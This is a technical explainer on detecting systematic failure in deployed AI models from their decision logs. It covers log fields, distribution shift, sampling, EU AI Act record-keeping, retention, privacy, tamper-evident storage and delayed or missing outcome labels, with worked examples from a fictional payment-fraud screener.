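# Detecting systematic failure in deployed AI models from their decision logs

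## What decision logs are and what counts as systematic failure

A decision log is a record of each decision made by a deployed model, meaning one in working use rather than in trials. Each entry records the model's input, its decision, the time and the model version. In a good log, each entry is later updated with information showing whether the decision was right. For a language model, or an agent that uses one for multi-step tasks, the equivalent is a session record containing the prompts, replies, calls to outside tools and any reasoning text, in order.

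An auditor or an angry customer needs a single entry. Someone who wants to know whether the model still works needs thousands of them.

### One entry, field by field

The example entry below, with fictional values, is from an online shop whose model screens card payments for fraud. It follows *A global log for medical AI* (2025), which proposes a common format for hospitals with one record per call to a model. The threshold and human override fields are added from the list in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026).

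| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Event identifier | 7f3a-0192 | Links the decision to its later outcome |
| Time | 2 March 2026, 14:07:31 | Places the decision in a series |
| Model version | payment-screen 4.2 | Separates one version's errors from another's |
| Caller | Web checkout | Shows which part of the business used the model |
| Inputs | €184; card from Spain; delivery to France; account 3 days old | Allows a search for what wrong decisions have in common |
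| Output | Fraud score 0.31 | Preserves the model's answer before any rule acted on it |
| Threshold and decision | Block at 0.60 or above; payment approved | Shows how the score became an action |
| Human override | None | Separates staff decisions from the model's |
| Outcome label | Empty until 1 May 2026, then "fraud" | Shows that the approval was wrong |

The outcome label is a fact, learned later, that shows whether a decision was right. The label delay is the time it takes to get that label, which is 60 days here. Without the outcome label in the last row, the log records only what the model did.

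The shop's web server also logs the event. Its entry records that a request arrived at 14:07:31 and that the server answered within 38 milliseconds with status code 200, which means success. The entry is accurate, but it doesn't show that the shop has just sent a €184 parcel to a thief. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, notes that a system can stay available and return technically valid answers while its predictions get worse. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes operational monitoring, which checks whether the service keeps running, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether it still works as intended. A server log is useful for operational monitoring but nearly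 useless for functionality monitoring.

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classed 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, meaning that no alert fired and people found the fault through an audit, a complaint or a manual check. This figure is rough. It excludes failures that nobody noticed, because only public incidents were counted. Bajaj also uses a broad definition of "AI system" that includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software.

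### Chance errors and failures with a cause

Suppose the shop's model makes 500 decisions a day and gets 4% of them wrong, which is 20 a day. Then something changes and the error rate rises to 5%, or 25 a day. To keep the arithmetic clean, every decision gets its outcome label exactly 60 days later. (Real fraud labels trickle in, and a blocked payment may never get one.)

Many of those errors are chance errors, which are scattered and have no common cause. The evidence at the checkout happened to be misleading, and a better model might have made the same mistake. The errors in a systematic failure share a cause, so they recur in a pattern, for instance on every payment from one card issuer.

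Such a failure can be present from the first day. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) describes a classic cause in lending. A bank only learns how accepted applicants repaid, so its next model trains on a sample that lacks outcomes for rejected applicants. If that model misjudges people unlike past borrowers, it does so from the start, and its log shows no drop in performance.

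Degradation is a decline from an earlier, acceptable level. To detect it, an operator compares new decisions with a baseline, which is either the earlier period or its error rate (4% in the shop). This comparison can't detect a fault that was already present during the baseline. To find that kind of fault, the operator has to compare groups of decisions with each other or with a standard from outside the log.

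A single entry almost never reveals either kind of systematic failure. On a day in the bad period, the shop's model makes 25 wrong decisions, of which about 20 would have been wrong anyway. A wrong decision picked at random therefore has a four in five chance of being unrelated to the new fault, and usually nothing in its entry shows whether it is. A whole day of entries is not much better, because at an unchanged 4% error rate, luck alone produces 25 or more errors on about 15% of days. Sixty days of entries are enough to reveal the failure. They hold 30,000 decisions, with 1,200 errors expected at the old rate and 1,500 at the new one. Chance typically moves a total of that size by only about 34, so an excess of 300 is too large to be luck.

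A single log entry is enough to prove that something broke if it is obviously absurd, such as a customer with a negative age, but it doesn't show whether the fault recurs.

### Three kinds of shift

Degradation often begins in the world the model describes. Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. P(X) is then the distribution of inputs, P(Y) says how common each outcome is, and P(Y|X) is the probability of an outcome given the inputs, which is the thing a predictive model tries to learn. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) starts from the two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

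P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

Each kind of shift is a change in one factor.

**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives the example of seasonal shopping, where people's buying habits change over the year but fraudsters' methods do not. Such a shift is sometimes harmless, but it can also raise a model's overall error rate. Suppose a shop's model gets 3% of domestic payments wrong and 13% of foreign ones. If one payment in ten comes from abroad, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 13% = 4%. If the holiday season doubles the foreign share, the rate rises to 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 13% = 5%. The model is as accurate on each kind of payment as it was before, but more of the payments are now foreign, and its error rate on those was always higher.

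**Concept drift** is a change in P(Y|X), which means the same inputs now lead to different outcomes. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy as a common case. An applicant is now more likely to default than last year's applicants with the same income and payment history. Because the inputs may look the same as before, concept drift is hard to notice until outcomes arrive.

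**Prior shift** is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. In winter, for example, more patients have flu, but flu causes symptoms at the same rate. Suppose 80% of patients with flu have a fever, as do 10% of other patients. When 5% of a clinic's patients have flu, a patient with a fever has flu with probability 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. When 30% of patients have flu, that probability rises to 77%. A model trained on summer patients will therefore underestimate the probability of flu in winter and miss cases.

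That calculation also shows that the terms overlap. P(Y|X) changed too, so the flu season is strictly concept drift as well. Moreno-Torres and colleagues avoid this overlap by classifying problems by the direction of causation. They reserve "covariate shift" for problems in which the inputs determine the outcome, and "prior probability shift" for problems in which the outcome produces the inputs. Others use the terms more loosely. The survey *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), for example, applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution.

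The narrow sense is more useful to an operator because the two kinds of change have different remedies. *What Changed?* (2026) recommends retraining when P(Y|X) changes, and reweighting the existing data or collecting more when only the inputs change. Retraining when only the inputs have changed wastes labels and can damage calibration, which is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. In practice, the two kinds of change usually occur together. If wages rise across a country, the distribution of incomes changes, and what a given income implies about a borrower probably changes too.

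### Changes in the system around the model

Decisions can get worse even when neither the world nor the model has changed. A deployed model is part of a larger system that prepares its data, routes requests to it, adds instructions and settings, and acts on its answers. A fault in any of these steps can make the result worse.

Failures often start in the data pipeline. Data integrity problems were the dominant kind of failure in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), where practitioners named them in six of seven sessions. For example, after an update, a supplier's system might start sending the shop amounts in cents although the model takes euros, so that a €184 order reaches the model as 18,400. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) strictly distinguish such corruption from drift. Corruption changes the observed input distribution,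 P(X), but not the relation the model should learn, so retraining on the bad data builds the error into the next version. Monitoring only the error rate is not enough to distinguish corruption from drift.

Systems built on language models can also fail because of changes outside the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes infrastructure bugs that lowered the quality of answers from the company's Claude models in August and September 2025. One bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that one cause of problems in April 2026 was a line telling the model to keep its replies short. Engineers had added it to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's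 request. In later tests that removed lines one at a time, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. A log with only the model's name and version would have looked the same before and after either change, so each entry should also record the route, the prompt and the settings.

### How often models degrade

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, found degradation in 91% of the cases they tried, and it matters what the cases were. They paired four standard methods (penalised linear regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network) with 32 datasets, making 128 pairs. For each simulated deployment they picked a random date, trained a model on the year before it, and tested that model on data from a random number of days later. Over 20,000 such simulations they tracked the ratio

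E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

where MSE is the mean squared error, t₀ the training date and dT the model's age in days. A ratio of 1 means as good as new. They chose datasets without gaps or abrupt changes, and only pairs that predicted well at the start.

Some pairs stayed near 1 for years, while others stayed accurate for a long time and then worsened sharply. On one dataset, the neural network performed well for about a year and then began to make more errors, while the linear model remained accurate, so drift in the data cannot fully explain the failure.

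However, none of the 128 models was deployed, and nobody retrained or repaired them during the study, though a competent operator would have. They predicted quantities such as flight delays or share prices rather than making decisions that are right or wrong. The paper does not state how far the ratio had to rise to count as degradation. Of the 32 datasets, 26 covered airports or stocks, which limits their variety. The study is good evidence that a model can decay even when its data look stable, but its 91% figure is a very poor estimate of the share of models in use that are failing.

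*AI Gone Astray* (2022) comes a little closer to practice. It used hospital records to rebuild commercial approaches to predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Of the several rebuilt models, the one that declined most fell from an AUC of 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The result still comes from a replica rather than a deployed model.

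### Origins and the order of work

The statistical methods for detecting systematic failure are older than the AI models they are now applied to. In the 1920s the physicist Walter Shewhart developed the control chart, which plots factory measurements over time against limits that allow for chance. In 1954 E. S. Page published a test that adds up small deviations until their total is too large to be chance. Sadeghian and colleagues list Page's test beside the Drift Detection Method of 2004, which checks whether a model's running error rate has risen above its lowest level. Banks took up the problem because of their supervisors. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) cites the US Federal Reserve's guidance SR 11-7 and the international Basel rules, which require ongoing validation of models. Software teams took it up later. According to Rao and colleagues, DevOps,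 which builds automated testing and monitoring into software development, came together around 2008, and a machine-learning version, MLOps, followed. The evidence for what works is still thin. In a review by Naveed and colleagues, nine of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool evaluated it in live production.

For the shop, the work comes down to seven tasks, roughly in this order:

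1. **Record** every decision with its inputs, output, time, version and surrounding settings.
2. **Match** each decision to its outcome label when the label arrives on day 60.
3. **Test** whether the error rate among labelled decisions has risen above the 4% baseline by more than chance allows. A strict test has a low false alarm rate, meaning that it seldom signals a failure when nothing has changed. The price is a longer detection delay, the time from the start of the failure to the alarm, counted here from the arrival of the first labels.
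4. **Watch proxy signals** in the meantime. These are quantities available at once, such as the share of payments the model blocks, that stand in for the unknown error rate. The shop needs them because 30,000 decisions, about 1,500 of them wrong, go out before the first label from the bad period comes back.
5. **Locate** the failing decisions by comparing slices, which are subsets with shared features, such as foreign payments or one model version.
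6. **Trace** the cause, whether a shift in the world or a change in the surrounding system.
7. **Correct** it by repairing the data, restoring an earlier version or retraining, and reopen the wrong decisions that someone can still put right.

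## Deciding what to record and how long to keep it

Analysts can rerun an improved statistical test on old log entries, but they usually can't recover a field that was never recorded. The introduction to *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a 2025 draft of an international standard on AI logging from the European standards body CEN, says that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. It is therefore safer to start with a generous list of fields and then remove fields deliberately, for reasons of cost or privacy.

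### What each field makes visible

The log should hold the **inputs** as the model received them, after every conversion and lookup. If a supplier's system sends cents instead of euros, the model receives 18,400 while the shop's order database still shows €184. A log copied from that database would show an ordinary payment with an odd score and no sign of the corrupted input. Rebuilding the inputs later also introduces errors. The customer's account in the example entry was 3 days old at the time of the payment. An analyst who looks up its age when the fraud label arrives on 1 May will find 63 days, so a failure confined to new accounts would not show up in the data.

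Recording the **score** can reveal problems that the decision alone does not. Suppose the scores of blocked payments fall from around 0.90 to around 0.65 over a few months. With a threshold of 0.60, the payments are all still blocked, so a log of decisions shows no change, but one more small drop would let the same kind of payment through in bulk. Scores are also needed to check the model's calibration.

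The **threshold** is worth recording because staff change it. If a manager raises it from 0.60 to 0.70 to placate blocked customers, more fraud gets through even though the model is as good as before. Without a record of the threshold, the model appears to have degraded, and the shop may retrain it unnecessarily. An analyst can often infer a single fixed threshold from the scores and decisions, but this is hard when the threshold differs by country and changes often.

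Recording **versions** lets an analyst tell a bad release from a general decline. Suppose the shop sends a fifth of its payments to a new model version that gets 9% of them wrong, while the old version stays at 4%. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 9% = 5%. Without a version field, the analyst would see this mild rise but couldn't compare the two groups and trace it to the new version. The code that prepares the data and a language model's system prompt need their own versions too. An easy method is to store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, which changes with any edit to the file, even one that nobody announced.

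The **route** is the server group, region or hardware that handled the request. Anthropic's 2025 misrouting bug at first affected only 0.8% of requests to one model. Even if all those answers had been bad, the overall error rate would have risen by less than one percentage point, which is easy to mistake for noise. Grouping requests by server would have made the affected ones stand out.

A log without a **human override** field can completely hide a decline in the model's accuracy. Suppose the model's errors rise from 20 to 25 a day, and staff who notice something odd begin to reverse five of them each day. A log that keeps only the final decision still shows the baseline of 20 errors a day, and the extra five appear only when those staff are away.

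Finally, each entry needs a **key** that also appears in the outcome record. The bank reports a disputed payment weeks later under its own reference number. If the shop never stored that number, it has to match the dispute to an order by amount and date, and it can't tell apart two €184 orders from the same afternoon.

A log also needs to include ordinary decisions. The draft standard lists triggers for logging, such as software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, model drift and human intervention. These entries help to reconstruct an incident. But if the shop logged nothing else, it couldn't calculate its error rate from the log, because the total number of decisions would be missing. For example, 25 errors a day is an error rate of 5% if the shop makes 500 decisions a day, but 2.5% if it makes 1,000.

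### Sampling

Some operators log only a random share of decisions to save money. This saves a meaningful amount for a service that handles millions of calls a day or keeps long session records. The shop has no reason to do it, because at two kilobytes an entry, a year of its decisions takes up only about 365 megabytes.

Sampling mainly makes it harder to detect failures in small slices of the traffic. Suppose one card issuer accounts for 25 of the shop's 500 daily payments, and the whole rise in the error rate comes from that issuer. Its errors go from 1 a day to 6, or from 4% of its payments to 24%. One week of a full log holds 175 of the issuer's payments, and once the labels arrive they show about 42 errors instead of the usual 7, which is easy to notice. A 1% sample picks up one of the issuer's payments every four days on average, so the same week yields one or two entries, probably with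 no errors. Even after sixty days, the sample holds only about 15 of the issuer's payments.

Stratified sampling is the usual remedy. The operator divides the decisions into groups, called strata, and samples each at its own rate. The shop could keep all 25 payments from the small issuer and 25 of the other 475, or one in 19. It would then record 50 entries a day, a tenth of the full log. On a typical bad day, those entries would contain 6 errors from the small issuer and 1 from the other payments.

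Dividing 7 by 50 gives an error rate of 14%, which is far too high because the sample over-represents the issuer. To get the true rate p, the analyst weights each stratum's error rate pₕ by its share Wₕ of all decisions:

p = Σ Wₕ pₕ = 0.05 × 24% + 0.95 × 4% = 5%

Each log entry must record the sampling rate of its stratum. If someone changes the rates and the log doesn't record it, the estimated error rate will jump even when the model's actual error rate has stayed the same.

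Stratification helps only with groups that someone anticipated. Failures in any other group are still sampled at the background rate of one in 19. A more reliable design keeps a short row for every decision, with the key, time, versions, route, score and decision, and samples only the bulky parts, such as full documents or prompts.

Sampling also has to keep related records together. If one system keeps a random 1% of decisions and another independently keeps a random 1% of outcomes, only one in 10,000 matched pairs remains. The systems can keep matching records by applying the same fixed rule to the event identifier, for example keeping every event whose identifier hashes to a number ending in 00.

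### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will soon require logging for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under safety law, such as medical devices. A lender's model for judging applicants is covered, but the shop's payment screening probably isn't, because Annex III exempts the detection of financial fraud from its entry on credit scoring. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it.

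| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically over its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system in use, inform the provider where relevant, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime |

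According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support the provider's monitoring under Article 72, and let the deployer monitor operation under Article 26. The text sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those fields are the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

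For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out which fields to record. *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends starting from the risk assessment. For each identified risk, the team asks whether existing logs would reveal the events that lead to it, defines new events if they wouldn't, and weighs the cost of recording them. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes an AI tool that checks for gaps in compliance, is stricter. It treats the system's identity, timestamp, input reference, output, operator and risk flags as mandatory, and counts it as a gap if a log consists only of samples or lacks a link to the system's version. These rules are sensible for anyone who wants to find failures, but most of them are an interpretation, because Article 12 has no such list for systems in general.

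Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. Serious incidents have separate reporting rules. Banks and other financial institutions keep their logs under financial services law instead, under exceptions in Article 26 for deployers and Article 19 for providers (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu).

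That site's page still gives the old starting date of 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the chapter containing Articles 12, 19 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. One reason given in its recitals is the late arrival of technical standards. A system on the market before its date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

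The postponement doesn't mention the chapter that contains Article 72. However, Article 72 is meant to let providers evaluate whether a system still meets the postponed requirements, so it probably has little practical force until those requirements apply. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, guidance with a template for monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027.

Two standards are supposed to supply the detail that the Act leaves out. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that its European companion had gone out for comment. CEN plans to publish the European editions on 14 June and 30 May 2027, about six months before the first deadline. Companies that follow a European standard are presumed to comply, but only after the EU has cited that standard in its Official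 Journal.

The European companion, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning, well enough to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A model can pass that check while its error rate climbs, because the conditions it is used in can change even if the version stays the same. The draft lists changes in prediction accuracy among the events that a log can include, and a provider who wants to detect degradation should log them.

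### Retention and label delay

Six months of logs may be too little to test a model. To compare a recent period with a baseline, the analyst needs entries from both, and the recent period is testable only after its last outcome label has arrived. By then the oldest baseline entry has reached an age of

label delay + length of recent period + length of baseline

For the shop, with 60 days of each, that is 180 days. Six months is 181 to 184 days, so the shop would have at most four days to run the comparison before it started losing baseline records.

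A lender is much worse off. Suppose defaults take up to two years to appear, and the lender wants to compare six months of loans with the six months before. It needs 24 + 6 + 6 = 36 months of entries. If it deletes entries after six months, none will last the two years needed to confirm that a loan didn't default. The log will still include loans that default within six months, but these may involve different people and causes than slower defaults.

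Short retention also hides gradual decline. If an error rate rises steadily from 4% to 5% over twenty months, it rises by only 0.3 percentage points within any six-month log, and by the time anyone looks, the records from before the decline have been deleted.

The Act's six months are a minimum. Both articles require a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for a loan model a period shorter than the label delay seems hard to justify. For irreversible harm, the European draft standard would similarly require providers to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For banks, the retention period depends on financial rules. In the United States, the Federal Reserve asked banks in SR 11-7, as issued in 2011, to compare forecasts with actual outcomes at a frequency that matched the model's forecast horizon. For long horizons, it also asked for evaluations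 over shorter periods, because the full data take so long to accumulate. Supervisors may have revised that text since, so a US bank would need to check the current version.

An operator that has to delete entries early, for instance to comply with data protection law, can keep daily counts of decisions and errors for each slice it cares about. These counts are enough to test whether the error rate has risen, but the operator can't use them to study a slice that nobody counted.

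### Decisions shared by people and models

The fields described so far record what the system did. In much high-risk work, however, a model makes a suggestion and a person decides, and the failure may be in how the person uses the suggestion. Suppose a model ranks job applications for recruiters, and the log records each ranking and each rejection. If the recruiters stop opening the applications in May and just reject the bottom half, the human check has failed systematically, but every logged field looks the same as in April.

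*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that ordinary system logs are insufficient for such work. By these it means records of inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. It proposes a minimum record with six further elements:

- transfers of authority between person and system
- the system's declared role and the role it actually played
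- points at which a person was supposed to check the work
- episodes in which someone noticed a misunderstanding and repaired it
- signs that the person and the system were working from a shared understanding
- who owned the final decision

The paper illustrates the proposal with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable in 2024 after its website chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. A transcript would show the wrong answer, but not what role the airline had intended for the chatbot or whether anyone was responsible for checking its answers.

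The paper's practical argument is convincing, but its legal argument is less secure because it relies on Article 12, which mentions human verification only for biometric systems. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) finds a stronger basis in Article 14, which requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system. On that reading, a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty and still be useless as evidence of oversight. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) likewise treats logging and oversight as separate duties. One invented workflow and one court case also can't establish how many more failures the longer record would catch.

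The longer record also costs more. According to CEN's logging draft, logging adds complexity and expense and can slow the system down. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing calls to language models. The tool let the team inspect calls and diagnose errors, but the company's logs identified only the customer organisation, not the person who had checked a result. Recording that person's identity would have required changes to the login and logging systems and might have conflicted with data privacy.

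An operator can start with only some of these fields. Recording who made the final decision, whether they opened the case, and how long they spent on it would be enough to expose the recruiters. But recording even these three fields is a form of staff surveillance, and in many workplaces the operator will have to justify it.

### Privacy and detail

The logs that are best for finding failures also contain detailed information about people. Rao and colleagues describe this trade-off between privacy and granularity in their report for NIST, which draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. The participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. One participant asked how to review system logs for reliability "in a privacy preserving manner". Timestamps and details of someone's activity can identify them even after their name is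 removed. Activity logs may also contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and a vendor's own privacy rules can slow an investigation.

The report collects concerns and doesn't measure how much detection power each privacy measure costs. That depends on the measure.

Replacing card numbers with codes loses little information that an analyst needs. If the operator computes each code from the card number with a secret key, the same card always gets the same code. An analyst can then see that twelve wrong approvals came from one card without learning its number.

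Storing coarser values can make a serious failure look minor. Suppose the shop records account age only as "under 30 days" or "older". Accounts under 3 days old make up a tenth of the younger group, and their error rate jumps to 20% while everyone else's stays at 4%. The younger group's overall error rate is then 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 4% = 5.6%. That is only slightly above 4%, and nothing in the log links the rise to the newest accounts.

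Storing identities separately from decisions is often a good compromise. The shop keeps names and addresses in a separate database that few people can access, and deletes them once the outcome label has arrived. If it deletes the key that links them to the decisions before then, the remaining entries can never get a label.

The conflict is sharpest for ethnicity, health and other specially protected data. An operator can't directly test whether a model fails one ethnic group more often without knowing who belongs to it. The European Union's 2026 amendment extends an existing permission to process such data for detecting and correcting bias, so that it also covers deployers and other AI systems. The permission applies only in exceptional cases where the processing is strictly necessary, and it is subject to safeguards, so it doesn't justify adding ethnicity to every log entry.

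### Protecting the log from changes

An operator whose log documents an expensive failure has a motive to edit it. Tamper-evident storage makes such edits detectable. The usual method chains the entries together with hashes. The system computes a hash hₙ for each entry from the entry's contents and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone later changes entry 500, its hash and every later hash no longer match. The operator could still recompute all the hashes from entry 500 onwards, so it regularly deposits the latest one with an outsider or on a public blockchain, where it can't be replaced unnoticed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes using a blockchain in this way for AI agents. *Traccia* (2026) describes a platform that stores hashes of each input and output and links decisions to the person who approved them. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft from the Internet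 Engineering Task Force, specifies verifiable records of agents' conversations, so that operators can later look for differences between intended and actual behaviour.

Outcome labels arrive after 60 days, and adding one to the original entry would break every later hash in the chain, so each label has to be a new entry with the same event identifier. Deleting personal data from an entry would also break the chain. To avoid this, the operator can store the personal data elsewhere and put only a hash in the chain, computed from the data together with a random value. Without the random value, someone could hash every possible card number and find the match.

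An intact chain proves that nobody altered the entries after the system hashed them, but the entries may already have been wrong. If the pipeline delivers 18,400 instead of €184, the chain preserves the wrong amount. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* makes the same point about human approvals, where a company can faithfully document a control that it designed or applied badly.

The chain also doesn't show decisions that were never logged. If the logger crashes for an hour or someone switches it off, the chain still has no broken links. The shop can catch this by comparing the number of log entries with the number of payments its bank processed. If the bank processed 500 payments on a day when the log holds 480 entries, 20 decisions are missing, which is as many as the model normally gets wrong in a day.

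## Matching logged decisions to their outcomes

The bank's reports of disputed payments reach the shop weeks after the decisions and in a different system, so the shop has to match each report to a decision in its log.

### Joining labels and counting by decision date

The join should start from the log and attach outcomes to it. Starting from the disputes drops every undisputed payment, and those make up most of the denominator of the error rate. Each label needs the key of its decision, along with its own date and source.

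Banks don't confirm that a payment was legitimate, so the shop has to infer "not fraud" from the absence of a dispute. That absence means little in the first few weeks, so an undisputed payment should have the status "not yet known" until enough time has passed. If the database fills the empty field with "correct" instead, it counts every new decision as a success before its outcome is known.

The shop's labels have so far all arrived on day 60, but real labels arrive at different times. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), which describes a fraud model at the payments company Ant International, reports the label delays for payments made in April and May 2026. Of the fraud labels received by 26 October, 65.5% had arrived within 30 days of the payment, 85.7% within 60, 93.9% within 90 and 98.3% within 120.

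Suppose the shop's labels arrive at that pace, every error is a fraud that the model approved, and the error rate has just risen from 4% to 5%. Each row below is a cohort, a group of decisions made in the same period. Each cohort here contains 30 days of payments, or 15,000, treated as the same age for simplicity.

| Age of cohort | Errors reported so far | Apparent error rate | Errors once all labels are in | Final error rate |
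|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 590 | 3.9% | 600 | 4% |
| 90 days | 564 | 3.8% | 600 | 4% |
| 60 days | 514 | 3.4% | 600 | 4% |
| 30 days | 491 | 3.3% | 750 | 5% |

When cohorts of different ages are compared, the model seems to get steadily better, and the one cohort in which it is failing looks best. The simplest way to avoid this mistake is to compare cohorts at the same age. At 30 days, the older cohorts each had about 393 reported errors and the newest had 491. Chance typically moves such a count by only about 20.

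Some teams count errors on the day the labels arrive, because those totals never need revising. This gives the wrong error rate whenever the volume of decisions changes. Suppose every label again takes exactly 60 days to arrive, and the shop handles 1,000 payments a day in December instead of 500. The model's 40 daily errors from December are reported in February, when the shop is back to 500 payments a day. Dividing 40 by 500 gives an error rate of 8%, although the true rate stayed at 4%. Counting by arrival date also attributes errors to the wrong version of the model. If the shop replaces its model on 1 June, all the labels that arrive that week are about the old model's decisions.

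### Estimating the final error rate from early labels

A maturation curve lets an analyst estimate a cohort's final error rate before all its labels are in. The curve gives the share F(a) of a cohort's eventual errors that have been reported by age a, and the analyst takes it from older cohorts:

estimated final errors = errors reported so far / F(a)

For the newest cohort in the table, the estimate is 491 / 0.655 = 750 errors, a rate of 5%. The division also magnifies chance variation, here to about 0.2 percentage points. For very young cohorts, the estimate is nearly useless. If only 5% of labels arrived within three days, a three-day-old cohort would have about 38 reported errors, and chance would move the estimated rate by about 0.8 points, almost as much as the rise the shop is looking for.

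The method assumes that people report errors as quickly as they used to. In Ant's data, 67.2% of April's labels had arrived by day 30, but only 64.1% of May's. An analyst who applied April's figure to May would underestimate the error rate by about 5%, estimating 3.8% when the true rate was 4%.

A larger change in reporting speed can look like a failing model. Suppose a bank adds a dispute button to its app, and the share of errors reported within 30 days rises from 65.5% to 82%. A cohort with the usual 600 errors then has 492 reports at 30 days, from which the old curve gives an estimated error rate of 5%. The analyst can tell whether the model is failing by waiting another 30 days. About 150 more reports will arrive in that time if it is, whereas at most 108 more will ever arrive if people are only reporting faster.

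Slower reporting hides failures. If fraudsters switched to small monthly charges that cardholders take longer to notice, a curve learned from older frauds would underestimate the damage.

Late labels can also make a good model look bad. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a detector that kept flagging accounts after the last date with confirmed cases. The newer flags looked like false alarms because the count of confirmed frauds had stopped rising, which the paper attributes to incomplete labels. Missing fraud labels also make approvals look better than they were.

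The time a cohort needs to mature varies greatly between fields:

- **Card fraud** takes months to settle. In Ant's data, 95% of the observed labels had arrived after 95 days and 99% after 135. Solozobov reports that payment companies commonly use observation windows of 120 days or more.
- **Credit** is slower. A lender that counts a loan as defaulted after 90 days of missed payments can't get a default label in under three months, and confirming that a loan is good takes longer still.
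- **Clinical risk** has the widest range. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found that sepsis began a median of 4.1 hours after arrival at hospital under one common definition. A model that predicts readmission within 30 days gets its last labels after 30 days, and for some other clinical outcomes the wait is years.

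Until the labels arrive, the operator has only proxy signals to go on, and any harm from new errors continues.

### Decisions that never get a label

When a lender refuses a loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. This is the problem of selective labels, in which the decision determines whether an outcome can be observed. Unlike late labels, these missing outcomes can't be recovered by waiting.

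The shop has the same problem, because a blocked payment can't lead to a dispute. Suppose its 20 daily errors consist of 12 frauds that the model approved and 8 honest customers that it blocked, out of 30 blocked payments. Then the model becomes too strict and blocks 35 payments a day, 13 of them from honest customers. It now makes 25 errors a day, which raises the true error rate from 4% to 5%. The labels don't show this increase, because the only labeled errors are still the 12 approved frauds, and the error rate among approved payments stays at 2.6%.

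Accepted cases are also a poor guide to refused ones. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, explain that a credit model looks better than it is when a lender tests it only on accepted applicants, since an earlier model rated them safest. If the earlier decisions depended only on recorded facts, an analyst can partly correct for this by giving more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble the refused ones. The correction fails if a loan officer also used something that isn't in the log, such as a court judgment against the applicant. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) adds that borrowers also act on private information when they decide whether to accept a loan offer.

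Without further assumptions, an analyst can only give a range for the error rate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) works out such limits for cases where the human decision-maker may know more than the log contains. For the shop on a bad day, the crudest range comes from allowing that anywhere from 0 to 35 of the blocked payments were honest. The total error rate then lies between 12/500 and 47/500, or 2.4% and 9.4%. That range is too wide to detect a rise from 4% to 5%.

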